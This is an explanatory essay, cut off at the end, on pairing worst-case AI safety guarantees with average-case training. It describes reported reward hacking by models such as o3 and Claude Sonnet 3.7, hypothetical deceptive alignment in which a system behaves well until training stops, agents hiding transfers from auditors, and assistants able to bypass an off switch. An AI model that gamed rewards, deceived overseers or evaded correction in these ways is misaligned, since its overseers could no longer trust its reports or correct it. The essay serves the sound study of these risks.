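# Combining a Worst-Case Safety Property with Average-Case Training

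## Average-case and worst-case standards for trained AI systems

Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behaviour, automatically adjusting the system until its scores are high, and checking the result on examples they held back, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes the system good on average, which is enough for many purposes. A translation tool that garbles one sentence in a thousand is still useful. The same error rate would be worrying in a system that controls a power grid, where one bad action could do irreparable damage. Some AI safety researchers therefore also want assurance about how a system behaves on even the rarest input it could receive. One proposed safety argument for advanced AI requires that assurance only on a narrow matter and relies on ordinary training for the rest.

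### How training shapes a system

A neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, turns an input into an output by means of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a language model the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. Training then repeats one small step a great many times. It runs the model on some examples, compares the output with the right answer (for a language model, the word that really did come next) and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A procedure named gradient descent works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss shrinks, and nudges them all:

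$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes programmers as specifying an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm then searches for parameters that do well on the objective. The programmers never pick the parameters, and they mostly learn what the system does on a given input by running it.

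Reinforcement learning is the variant of training used for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The system acts, often over many steps, a grader assigns a reward, and the updates make the choices that led to high reward more likely. Coding models learn this way. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers supply a snapshot of a software project, a description of a fault and a set of hidden tests, and the model is rewarded for passing the tests. The method scales well because no person has to judge the code.

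Either way, training pushes up an average. Let $D$ be the training distribution, meaning the inputs that training draws on together with how often each comes up. If $f(x)$ is the system's output on input $x$ and $R(x, f(x))$ is its score, training looks for parameters that make

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(x, f(x))]$$

as large as possible, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs from $D$. (A loss is a score with the sign reversed.) Each input counts in proportion to its frequency. An input that comes up once in ten million barely registers, and one that never comes up has no weight at all.

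Inputs of that last sort matter in practice because the conditions in which people use a system seldom match those in which it was trained, a mismatch researchers call distributional shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a fictional cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so an agent pursuing either goal could have a perfect training average. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may skilfully find its way to a red object.

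### Two systems with the same average

Testing usually measures average-case performance too, since developers train on one set of data and test on another, as DeepMind (2019) pointed out. The company reserved the word "robustness" for acceptably high performance even in the worst case. An average-case standard requires the expression above to be high, while a worst-case standard requires some condition to hold for every $x$ the system could meet, however rare.

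Two systems with the same average score can have very different worst cases. In an invented example, each system makes 100 million decisions over its working life, every decision carries an equal share of the value at stake, and a grader scores each one from 0 to 1. System A makes a tiny error every time and always scores 0.999999. System B scores 1 except on one decision in a million, when it does something disastrous and scores 0. Both average 0.999999. Over its lifetime, System A loses a millionth of the value at stake, spread too thinly for anyone to notice. System B causes about 100 disasters, which would destroy all of the value if each destroyed a hundredth of it.

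The systems look alike because the grader's scale stops at 0, and extending the scale would separate them. A disaster that destroys a hundredth of the total destroys as much value as a million ordinary decisions produce. If the grader scores it at minus a million, System B's average drops to about zero while System A's stays where it was. In principle, then, an average can account for catastrophe if it includes the right losses at the right frequencies. But training can only penalise a disaster that happens during training. In 100,000 training decisions, System B would cause no disasters about nine times in ten, and gradient descent would then have nothing to correct.

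Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, name two ways failures can escape average-case training. The inputs may change, either through ordinary shift or because an adversary chooses them, or the inputs may stay the same but the failure is too improbable to show up during training. Human oversight is also limited, since people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in use. In their NeurIPS presentation, Ziegler and colleagues said that good average-case performance is the aim when no single action is catastrophic, but that avoiding worst-case failures becomes important when catastrophe is possible.

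"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" describes an experiment in which average-case and worst-case measures gave different results. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier blocked any continuation that injured a character, with injury standing in for catastrophe. The team hired people to write passages that fooled the classifier, then trained it on those passages. On an ordinary test set, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after this extra training. But the training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool it, from 13 to 26 minutes per success with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. Two misses are too few to reveal a modest improvement, so the test-set result is only weak evidence that nothing changed there. Still, that result alone would have shown no benefit from the training, and contractors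 could still fool the classifier afterwards.

Engineers sometimes count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. In the 2022 interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that his team had hoped for many more nines than it got. System B has six nines.

### Reward hacking and deceptive alignment

A high average can also conceal behaviour that nobody wanted, and then rarity need not come into it.

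Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores highly in a way the developers or users did not intend. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, disabling its own vision so that it would find none. There are now many real cases. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of tasks in which one file was empty, and told them that the checker applied only a loose format test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program, wrote one that found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed. Misunderstanding does not explain all of these cases. After o3 produced one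 such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the model and the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the rate of reward hacking rose by between 32% and 170%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two of Anthropic's models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gui found that nearly every model in a more recent set searched for the answer in the project's version history or elsewhere on the disk instead of working it out. But Gui had removed the answers beforehand and chosen tasks hard enough to tempt the models, so this finding measures attempts under provocation. The mechanism is not in much doubt, since reinforcement learning strengthens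 whatever behavior scores well, including reward hacking.

Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. In Hubinger and colleagues' illustration, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own goal is corner B. The robot plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. It therefore goes to A in the first two rounds, which lets it keep its goal and reach B in the remaining three.

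On their account, this requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond the next parameter update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. They presented this account in 2019 as a hypothesis. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler described two things such a system could do. It could wait for a clear sign that training is over, which amounts to exploiting a distributional shift, or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. A system that misbehaved at random in this way would have the same record as System B.

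### Malign and benign failure

Deceptive alignment is one form of malign failure, which is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. For example, an accounting agent might hide transfers from auditors so that it can keep making them. Benign failure is incompetence or error, as when a delivery robot that has never encountered snow drives into a ditch. "Benign" describes only the cause of the failure, and the harm can still be severe, as when an incompetent controller blacks out a city. But errors do not push events in any consistent direction, whereas in a malign failure the system uses its full ability to pursue a goal nobody chose, which is worse the more capable the system is.

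The line between making a mistake and competently working against the user can blur. A system might estimate its user's preferences slightly wrong, then search with great skill for the plan that best satisfies that estimate, and end up working against the user.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something close to this distinction. They ran models many times on the same question and split the error into two parts:

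$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from run to run, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes each time. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error, so 0 means entirely consistent mistakes and 1 means entirely inconsistent ones. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier.

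Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI accidents may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some reassurance about malign failure, but it is limited for two reasons. Bias is a loose stand-in for an unintended goal, since a consistent wrong answer on a science test is usually a misconception. Incoherence is also only a share of the errors, so errors that are mostly noise can still include a few coherent failures, which are what a worst-case standard is concerned with.

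### Why the worst-case standard has to be narrow

No developer can meet the safest standard, which would require a system to do well at every task on every input. Any useful system will face questions it cannot get right, if only because it lacks information. For example, no amount of training will let a forecaster predict every election correctly. A guarantee also needs a condition that somebody can check, and no one has specified what good performance would be in every situation. Nor is it clear that more skilled systems would meet the standard. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that game-playing systems far better than any human were still highly vulnerable to opponents who searched for their weaknesses. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will continue to lag behind average-case ability.

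One proposal is therefore to set a much weaker standard that applies to every input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, adopts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which has to meet two conditions. First, a system's makers should be satisfied with it if it always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard task much harder.

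The latter condition is plausible because the bar is so low. Honest mistakes are acceptable, as is accomplishing nothing of interest, so a system that has no idea of the right answer still has an acceptable option. The forecaster is allowed to be wrong about the election but not to cross a bright line, for instance by falsifying its record to deceive its overseers. System A's 100 million small errors would all be acceptable. Whether System B's disasters are acceptable depends on what they are, because a catastrophic mistake made in good faith crosses no bright line.

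Developers cannot ensure even this modest property just by adding it to the training score. Hubinger notes that doing so guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average, and only while the inputs in use follow the same distribution as those in training.

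## The combined argument and its six premises

In posts written between 2016 and 2021, Paul Christiano worked out most of the proposal to pair a narrow guarantee with ordinary training. He changed what the guarantee was supposed to cover during that time, which explains why the argument needs more premises than its short version suggests.

### How the division developed

In *Learning with catastrophes*, a 2016 post that he republished in 2019, Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He rated a learning system separately on its probability of causing a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it causes none. At this stage the guarantee covered any catastrophically bad decision, including blunders.

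By February 2018 Christiano had narrowed the goal to ruling out malign failures, which worried him more than benign ones and which he thought easier to rule out. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He was not confident that anyone would manage to rule out even the malign ones, and he considered the difficulty of worst-case guarantees one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might turn out to be impossible. He later updated the essay under the title "Worst-case guarantees", and in 2019 Hubinger built *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* on his notion of acceptable behaviour.

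In 2021 Christiano asked what would remain of the problem in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. Developers could then keep collecting data and retraining. When conditions changed, the system might do badly for a while, but the damage would be small, and the main difficulty would be finding a good objective to train on. He suggested that the alignment problem splits approximately into this low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. A reader joked that physics research could be split the same way, which is partly fair, but Christiano's split has one advantage. Low stakes is an assumption about the setting a system works in, so nobody can meet it simply by assuming that the system has good intentions.

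In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ziegler credited the breakdown to Christiano. One part, he said, is the difficulty of judging whether an action is good. The other would remain even with a perfect training signal, because producing that signal constantly might take too many resources once the system is in use, and a few bad actions could be irrecoverable. Filan asked whether solving both parts would make everything fine by construction. "I think that's the hope, yeah," Ziegler replied, at least for alignment problems.

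However, the worst-case guarantee is not enough to make the setting low-stakes. As Christiano narrowed it, the guarantee covers only malign failures, whereas a low-stakes setting excludes great harm from a few decisions, whatever the cause. The guarantee therefore permits a disastrous mistake made in good faith, and retraining would come too late because the damage is immediate. The argument needs a separate premise to exclude such mistakes.

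### What a notion of acceptability has to achieve

The two conditions that Hubinger quotes from Christiano are in tension. The first is that acceptable behaviour and a high average reward are together enough, so the definition of acceptable must exclude every intolerable failure that a good average could hide. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make hard tasks much harder, so capable systems must be able to meet the requirement without giving up much. A rule against ever causing harm is strict enough for the first condition, but no surgical robot could follow it and still operate. A rule against printing one particular word would easily meet the second but protect against almost nothing.

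Hubinger gives three examples of qualities that acceptability might include: corrigibility (accepting correction from overseers), non-deception, and myopia (roughly, not pursuing long-term goals). He does not prove that any of them meets both conditions.

The best system that meets such a requirement might be worse at its job than the best system without it, or just as good but much harder to find by training. Either would tempt a developer to drop the requirement. Ziegler called the loss of capability an "alignment tax", and his team tried to measure it in the experiment with injuries in fiction. Filtering out injurious continuations had little effect on the quality of the stories, as judged by human raters. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team measured quality only one sentence ahead, which Ziegler admitted might be "easy mode", and avoiding injuries in a story is a much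 simpler constraint than never deceiving an overseer.

The main reason to expect the safety guarantee to reduce performance only slightly is that dangerous behaviour may be easy to avoid with a wide margin. An accounting agent has many ways to keep the books, and very few of them involve hiding transfers from auditors. The obvious objection is that bigger jobs may be different. If a government used an AI system to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe would be part of all the system's reasoning and could not be treated as a small extra condition. Defenders of dividing the argument this way can reply that preventing a war is a skill, like playing chess, while the guarantee only forbids the system to use its skills against its overseers. The reply seems right, but it leaves the prevention of a great many disasters to the average-case half of the argument, which offers no guarantee.

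Even a perfect guarantee of acceptability would cover only the worst case. Doing nothing is acceptable, so a system could satisfy the property and still be useless. To get good average behaviour, developers also need the ordinary methods of outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that rewards what people want.

### The six premises

Christiano's claim that acceptable behaviour and a high average reward are enough contains several assumptions. "Always" has to include the system as it will be after further training. "High reward" has to mean that the system did well, and a grader's good opinion is no substitute. The average has to cover the decisions the system really faces, which change over time. No author sets out a complete list, but the argument appears to need six premises:

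1. Property: the system never behaves unacceptably, on any input it could meet.
2. Correction: continued training removes other mistakes faster than their harm adds up.
3. Signal: the reward or label that training uses is accurate.
4. Recoverability: acceptable mistakes are small, and people can recover from them.
5. Preservation: training never destroys the property.
6. Independence: no single cause breaks both the guarantee and the training that is supposed to handle everything else.

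The combined argument is that the system never deceives or disempowers its overseers, now or after any later update, so they can always see what it does and retrain it. They can repair the damage from its other mistakes. The training signal accurately indicates how the system should change, and training makes that change before the losses become serious. No hidden fault undermines both the safety property and the training.

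When a system handles a new situation badly, the next round of training can usually correct it. The dangerous case is a system that fails by dismantling the mechanism that would have corrected it. The worst-case safety property is meant to rule out that case, and the rest of the argument depends on the mechanism still being in place.

### Adding up the expected loss

A simple sum shows how the halves fit together. Let $V$ be the total value at stake and $p$ the probability that the system behaves unacceptably at least once in its working life. Let $L$ be the expected loss from acceptable mistakes if the property holds throughout. Then

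$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; p \times V + (1-p) \times L \;\le\; p \times V + L$$

The first term treats any breach of the property as losing the whole value at stake, because a system that has escaped correction might do anything afterwards. This is deliberately pessimistic, since overseers might catch a single lie and survive it. Hubinger finds that the guarantee becomes significantly better in cases where a deployment goes wrong only after several unacceptable acts.

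Take the invented example of 100 million equally important decisions again, with the total value set to 1. Suppose that $p$ is 0.001. Suppose also that the inputs change ten times during the system's life, and that after each change it wastes a tenth of the value of every decision until training catches up, a million decisions later. A million decisions carry a hundredth of the total value, so each episode costs 0.001 and all ten cost 0.01. The bound is

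$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.01 = 0.011$$

or just over 1% of everything at stake. Ordinary mistakes account for most of it, and halving them would lower the bound far more than halving $p$ would.

That does not make $p = 0.001$ easy to achieve. If the risk were the same on every decision and independent between decisions, it would have to be about one in 100 billion per decision. System B's rate of one disaster per million decisions is 100,000 times that.

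Expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of a thousandth of the value and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, though many people would not consider these equal. Ziegler told Filan that AI systems must never take control from humanity, whereas more recoverable failures at some low rate might be "sort of fine". Someone who agrees with him should look at the two terms separately as well as their sum.

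### What fails without each premise

The inequality is arithmetic, so it stays true whichever premise fails. What disappears is the reason to believe that $p$ or $L$ is small.

Without the property, nothing limits $p$. Developers could still use adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the system fail and training on them, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways a catastrophe could still happen. Users might accidentally find an input that the developers missed, or they might search for one deliberately with more resources than the developers had. Or the system might hold back whenever it suspects that it is in training. Developers cannot simply test for these failures, because nobody can safely give a system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this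 difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Good average behaviour does not help much either, because one breach can end the retraining that maintains it.

If correction fails, small mistakes persist. Suppose in the invented example that the ten changes come at equal intervals, starting at the outset, and that each permanently wastes a further tenth of every decision's value. The loss from acceptable mistakes rises from 0.01 to 0.55, even though the system never crosses a bright line. Training might also work too slowly, with each new change coming before the system has adapted to the last. Current proposals rely on this premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns systems trained by having AIs argue before a judge, and it depends on continued training to keep the error rate during use below the limit set beforehand.

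An inaccurate signal is harder to notice, because training appears to succeed. Filan gave the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. Its board would have to reward decisions that are good for long-run profit without being sure which decisions those are. If the signal consistently favours a choice that wastes a tenth of the value, the system will learn to make that choice, and more training will make it do so more reliably. Its scores will be excellent throughout, even though the total loss is 0.1. Low stakes do not solve this problem. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and he thought that AI could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand the pieces.

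The recoverability premise covers disastrous honest mistakes. If all of System B's 100 disasters were honest mistakes, the property would hold perfectly and $p$ would be zero, yet the system would still destroy everything. The system might learn from the first disaster to avoid the second, but that helps little if the first is large enough. Mistakes that would be easy to absorb one at a time can also be a problem if they happen together. Developers can break a big task into small decisions and, for example, have several copies of the system vote on each one. This works well against random errors but much less well against errors that all the copies share, which can occur at the same time.

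Preservation and correction are in tension because each update that fixes a mistake also changes the parameters, so a guarantee about the system before the update does not automatically apply afterward. Suppose the system in the example goes through 1,000 updates. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the property, the total risk is about 0.001, the figure used above. If the chance is one in 10,000, the risk is nearly 0.1, and the bound on expected loss rises almost tenfold. Updating less often would reduce this risk but leave ordinary mistakes in place for longer. Hubinger points out that the task is easier because the guarantee only has to hold for systems that training could pass through, not for every possible system.

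The two terms can be added even if they are not independent, because the first term already counts the full value whenever the property fails. The independence premise matters because developers have to estimate both numbers, and one hidden fault could make both estimates wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the overseers have a blind spot that invalidates all their evidence, the bound rises to about 0.06, more than five times the original figure. That 5% should have been included in $p$ from the start, but developers who share the blind spot would have had no reason to include it.

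Some candidates for such a fault are known. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques to layers of defence, which add little protection if the same conditions defeat them all. Its examples of such conditions include AI systems that tend to collude, developers who are unwilling to pay for safety, and tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to perform. The last would undermine both halves of the argument, because overseers who cannot tell good work from bad will reward the wrong things and may not recognise unacceptable behaviour. Ziegler also told Filan that a poor oversight signal can itself produce a deceptively aligned system.

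### Whether corrigibility would be enough

Developers may not need to aim at preventing catastrophe at all. When Christiano republished *Learning with catastrophes*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that even a corrigible agent of low ability would probably know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. He supported research on stronger guarantees, but thought it could still be fine to aim for corrigibility alone if they proved too difficult or too costly.

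Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that developers need the worst-case half to get a corrigible agent. Without it, they could get an agent that looks corrigible on the training distribution but does something malign after deployment. Shah accepted this and said it made much more sense to him that learning to avoid catastrophes was necessary for corrigibility.

In reply, Dai treats corrigibility as a candidate for the worst-case property, whereas Shah had presented it as an alternative. Dai does not answer Shah's other point, that a corrigible agent would have enough sense to avoid disasters. That is a claim about recoverability, and whether it holds depends on the job. A household robot that accepts correction may well know enough not to start a fire, but a power-grid controller that is just as willing to accept correction could still black out a city before anybody could correct it.

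Shah also questioned what counts as a catastrophe. Some environments will produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent does, so no agent could pass there if the judge looked only at outcomes. The judge therefore has to consider the agent's decisions, which Shah suspected would come down to asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Christiano had already required both a catastrophically bad decision and a situation the agent could reasonably be expected to handle, but Shah asked how a judge would tell. He thought the aim would then be closer to "robust corrigibility" than to never letting a catastrophe happen. Another commenter, rmoehn, saw a practical reason to prefer the weaker aim, since an agent responsible for preventing every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and warding off disasters instead of doing its job.

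## Formal models that score catastrophe and ordinary reward separately

Several mathematical models treat the chance of catastrophe separately from ordinary reward, with proofs that a learner can do well on both. The proofs rely on strong assumptions, usually a trustworthy judge or adviser and a safe option that is always available. Most of the models count irreparable harm from any cause as a catastrophe, so they are closer to Christiano's 2016 guarantee than to his later, narrower one about malign failure.

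### Christiano's hardening loop

In *Learning with catastrophes*, a system acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the system observed and did. An oracle, a judge assumed to be right, labels transcripts as catastrophic or not. Christiano suggested using a quality-assurance analyst as the oracle.

The oracle can judge imagined transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system has acted in the world. The system cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, because there is no time to wait for an analyst before each action. One real catastrophe counts as immediate failure. Christiano looks at the probability of such a failure, and also compares the learner's total reward with what the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in some class could earn without ever making a catastrophic decision.

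With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could harden any competent learner by repeating this procedure before every real episode:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and have the oracle judge each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, let the real episode begin.

When the loop stops, the next episode cannot produce a catastrophe, because the search has already covered everything the world might do. The loop eventually stops because each pass through step 2 gives the learner a mistake to learn from, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of them. Christiano bounds the number of passes by the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

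Step 1 requires too much computation. If an episode contains 20 observations and each can take 10 values, there are $10^{20}$ sequences to try. Trying a billion a second would take about 3,000 years, and doubling the length of the episode squares the number of sequences. Christiano proposed replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, as in adversarial training, but then the proof holds only if the adversary finds every failure that the world could cause.

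### Bandits with rare and very large losses

Follow-up models asked how much data a learner needs if it cannot search everything. They used bandits, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of its own choice. They combined the two scores into one:

$$M = R - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the probability of catastrophe, and $\tau$ is the risk tolerance, which might be as small as $10^{-20}$. This is the remedy suggested earlier for System B, whose grader needed a much larger penalty for disasters.

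But large penalties slow learning. The number of trials a standard bandit algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of possible scores, and that range is about $1/\tau$. If the tolerance $\tau$ is one in a million, the square is about $10^{12}$.

A learner with a rough idea of which inputs are dangerous can avoid this by deliberately sampling those inputs and capping the penalty. Suppose its guess never understates the true concentration of danger on any input by more than a factor of 100. If rewards go up to 1 and the learner may end up 0.1 short of the best arm, the factor of $10^{12}$ falls to about 12,000. But a learner whose guess gives no weight to the inputs where catastrophes happen gets no guarantee.

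That model also has a separate exploration phase, in which the learner may choose catastrophic arms because its choices are simulated or judged by overseers rather than carried out. The assumption that these choices are harmless would fail if the system could escape its simulation.

A later version dropped the separate phase and let an adversary choose the situations. At each step the learner either explores, seeing the reward and the risk but earning nothing, or deploys, earning a reward it does not see. The method needs one arm that is always safe, and estimates of how often to check for catastrophe that are never too low and not too high overall. Over $T$ steps, the number of explorations and the regret (how much worse the learner does in total than the best single arm) then both grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, however small $\tau$ is. For 100 million decisions, $T^{5/6}$ is about 4.6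 million, so ignoring constants, the learner would explore on nearly 5% of them.

### Asking a mentor for help

A learner may not need to try dangerous actions if it can ask someone who knows better. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

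These payoffs have to be multiplied, since surviving 100 steps means surviving each one in turn. Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs, and its guarantees let the total loss grow without limit as long as the average loss shrinks. System B's average payoff of 0.999999 looks excellent, but its chance of getting through 100 million decisions without a disaster is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^8} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

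Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero, and the agent to ask the mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, as the number of steps grows.

The agent must also be able to apply advice about one input to similar inputs. If $\mu(x, y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action there, they assume that

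$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In words, the cost of following the mentor's advice for a different input $x'$ is at most proportional to its distance from $x$.

They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Here is a small version of their construction, with invented numbers. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent has two possible actions, and $L$ is 1. The range is divided into a million equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to one in two million at the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so advice about one section is useless in the others. The mentor always knows which action is safe and never causes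 a catastrophe.

Let the agent make 100 million decisions and ask for help on 10,000 of them. It never asks about at least 990,000 sections, and there it can only guess, so it picks the wrong action in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of one in four million. The total risk is therefore about

$$10^8 \times 0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4 \times 10^6} \approx 12.4$$

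and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million. The agent's individual errors are tiny, and there are simply too many of them.

An agent that asks on 1% of its decisions could cover all million sections. But if the range had two million sections, each with half the risk, the agent would avoid catastrophe only about one time in twenty. In the worst case, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the fraction of decisions on which it asks, so it cannot let that fraction shrink to zero.

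The positive theorem rules out such worlds by assuming that an ordinary online learner could learn the mentor's policy if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too rich. One version requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner. The other requires only finite VC dimension, which measures how many inputs the class can label in every possible way, but the inputs must come from distributions that do not concentrate too heavily on a few points. The coin-toss world meets neither condition because the number of independent answers in it grows without limit.

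The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The agent also asks for help before taking an action if the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took that action, which limits how bad each mistake can be. For $n$-dimensional inputs, with the other quantities fixed, the regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T$, and the number of questions grows no faster than $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} \log T$.

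Those rates are slow. For 100 million one-dimensional decisions, they give a regret of about 0.002 and about 4.6 million questions, before including constants and logarithms, which make both worse. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.4 and the agent asks on roughly 65% of its decisions. Real inputs such as images or documents usually have far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem is evidence that safe learning is possible in principle but gives no useful number for a real system.

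Avoiding catastrophe is the only goal in that model. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where their actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently. This is a demanding test, since many earlier guarantees could be satisfied by an agent that caused irreparable damage and then did as well as possible afterward.

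Their proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also earn high reward. This guarantee is broad, since it roughly requires the agent to stay close to the mentor in everything that might matter, and an agent that does so also earns about what the mentor earns. The result therefore doesn't support resting a whole safety argument on a narrow guarantee.

### Imitating a demonstrator

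The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts with a list of possible models of a demonstrator and a prior probability for each, and does not rely on a notion of similar inputs. It updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts, and at each step it considers only the most probable models. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

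Suppose there are two actions and two serious models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator takes action one with probability 40% and action two with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. If either model is correct, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would.

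The overall probability of an action can still rise. If the 70/30 model is correct, the imitator takes action two 30% of the time and the demonstrator takes it another 9%, for a total of 39% instead of 30%. Such excesses can compound over many steps, so the theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely gives only a weak guarantee.

How weak this bound is depends on a setting $\alpha$, which controls how many models the imitator considers. If the true model has a prior probability of one in a thousand and $\alpha$ is one in a million, the true model stays under consideration forever with probability at least 0.999. But over 100 million decisions between two actions, the bound on a bad event is informative only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is smaller than one divided by a number with about three trillion digits. With the same figures, the theorem on how often the imitator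 asks for help does not limit the number of questions.

The guarantee is much better for actions the demonstrator would never take. As long as the true model is on the list, an action with probability zero under the demonstrator also has probability zero under the imitator. The guarantee therefore suits absolute prohibitions. If the demonstrator never falsifies records, the imitator won't either, unless it has dropped the true model from the list, which is unlikely.

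In a toy experiment, the imitator performed far better than the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent whose clients leave if its restaurant recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. However, the candidates included the true model by construction. The proofs make the same assumption, although Cohen and colleagues admit that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. The proofs also require $\alpha$ to be well below the prior probability of the true model, which nobody knows. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that the world reacts the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator acts.

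### Ranking safety above task reward

The approaches so far limit catastrophe by consulting somebody. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build the priority into the agent's objective. The setting is an off-switch game, in which an assistant can act at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off, or shut itself down. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

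$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

The scores $U_1$ to $U_5$ reward, in order, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

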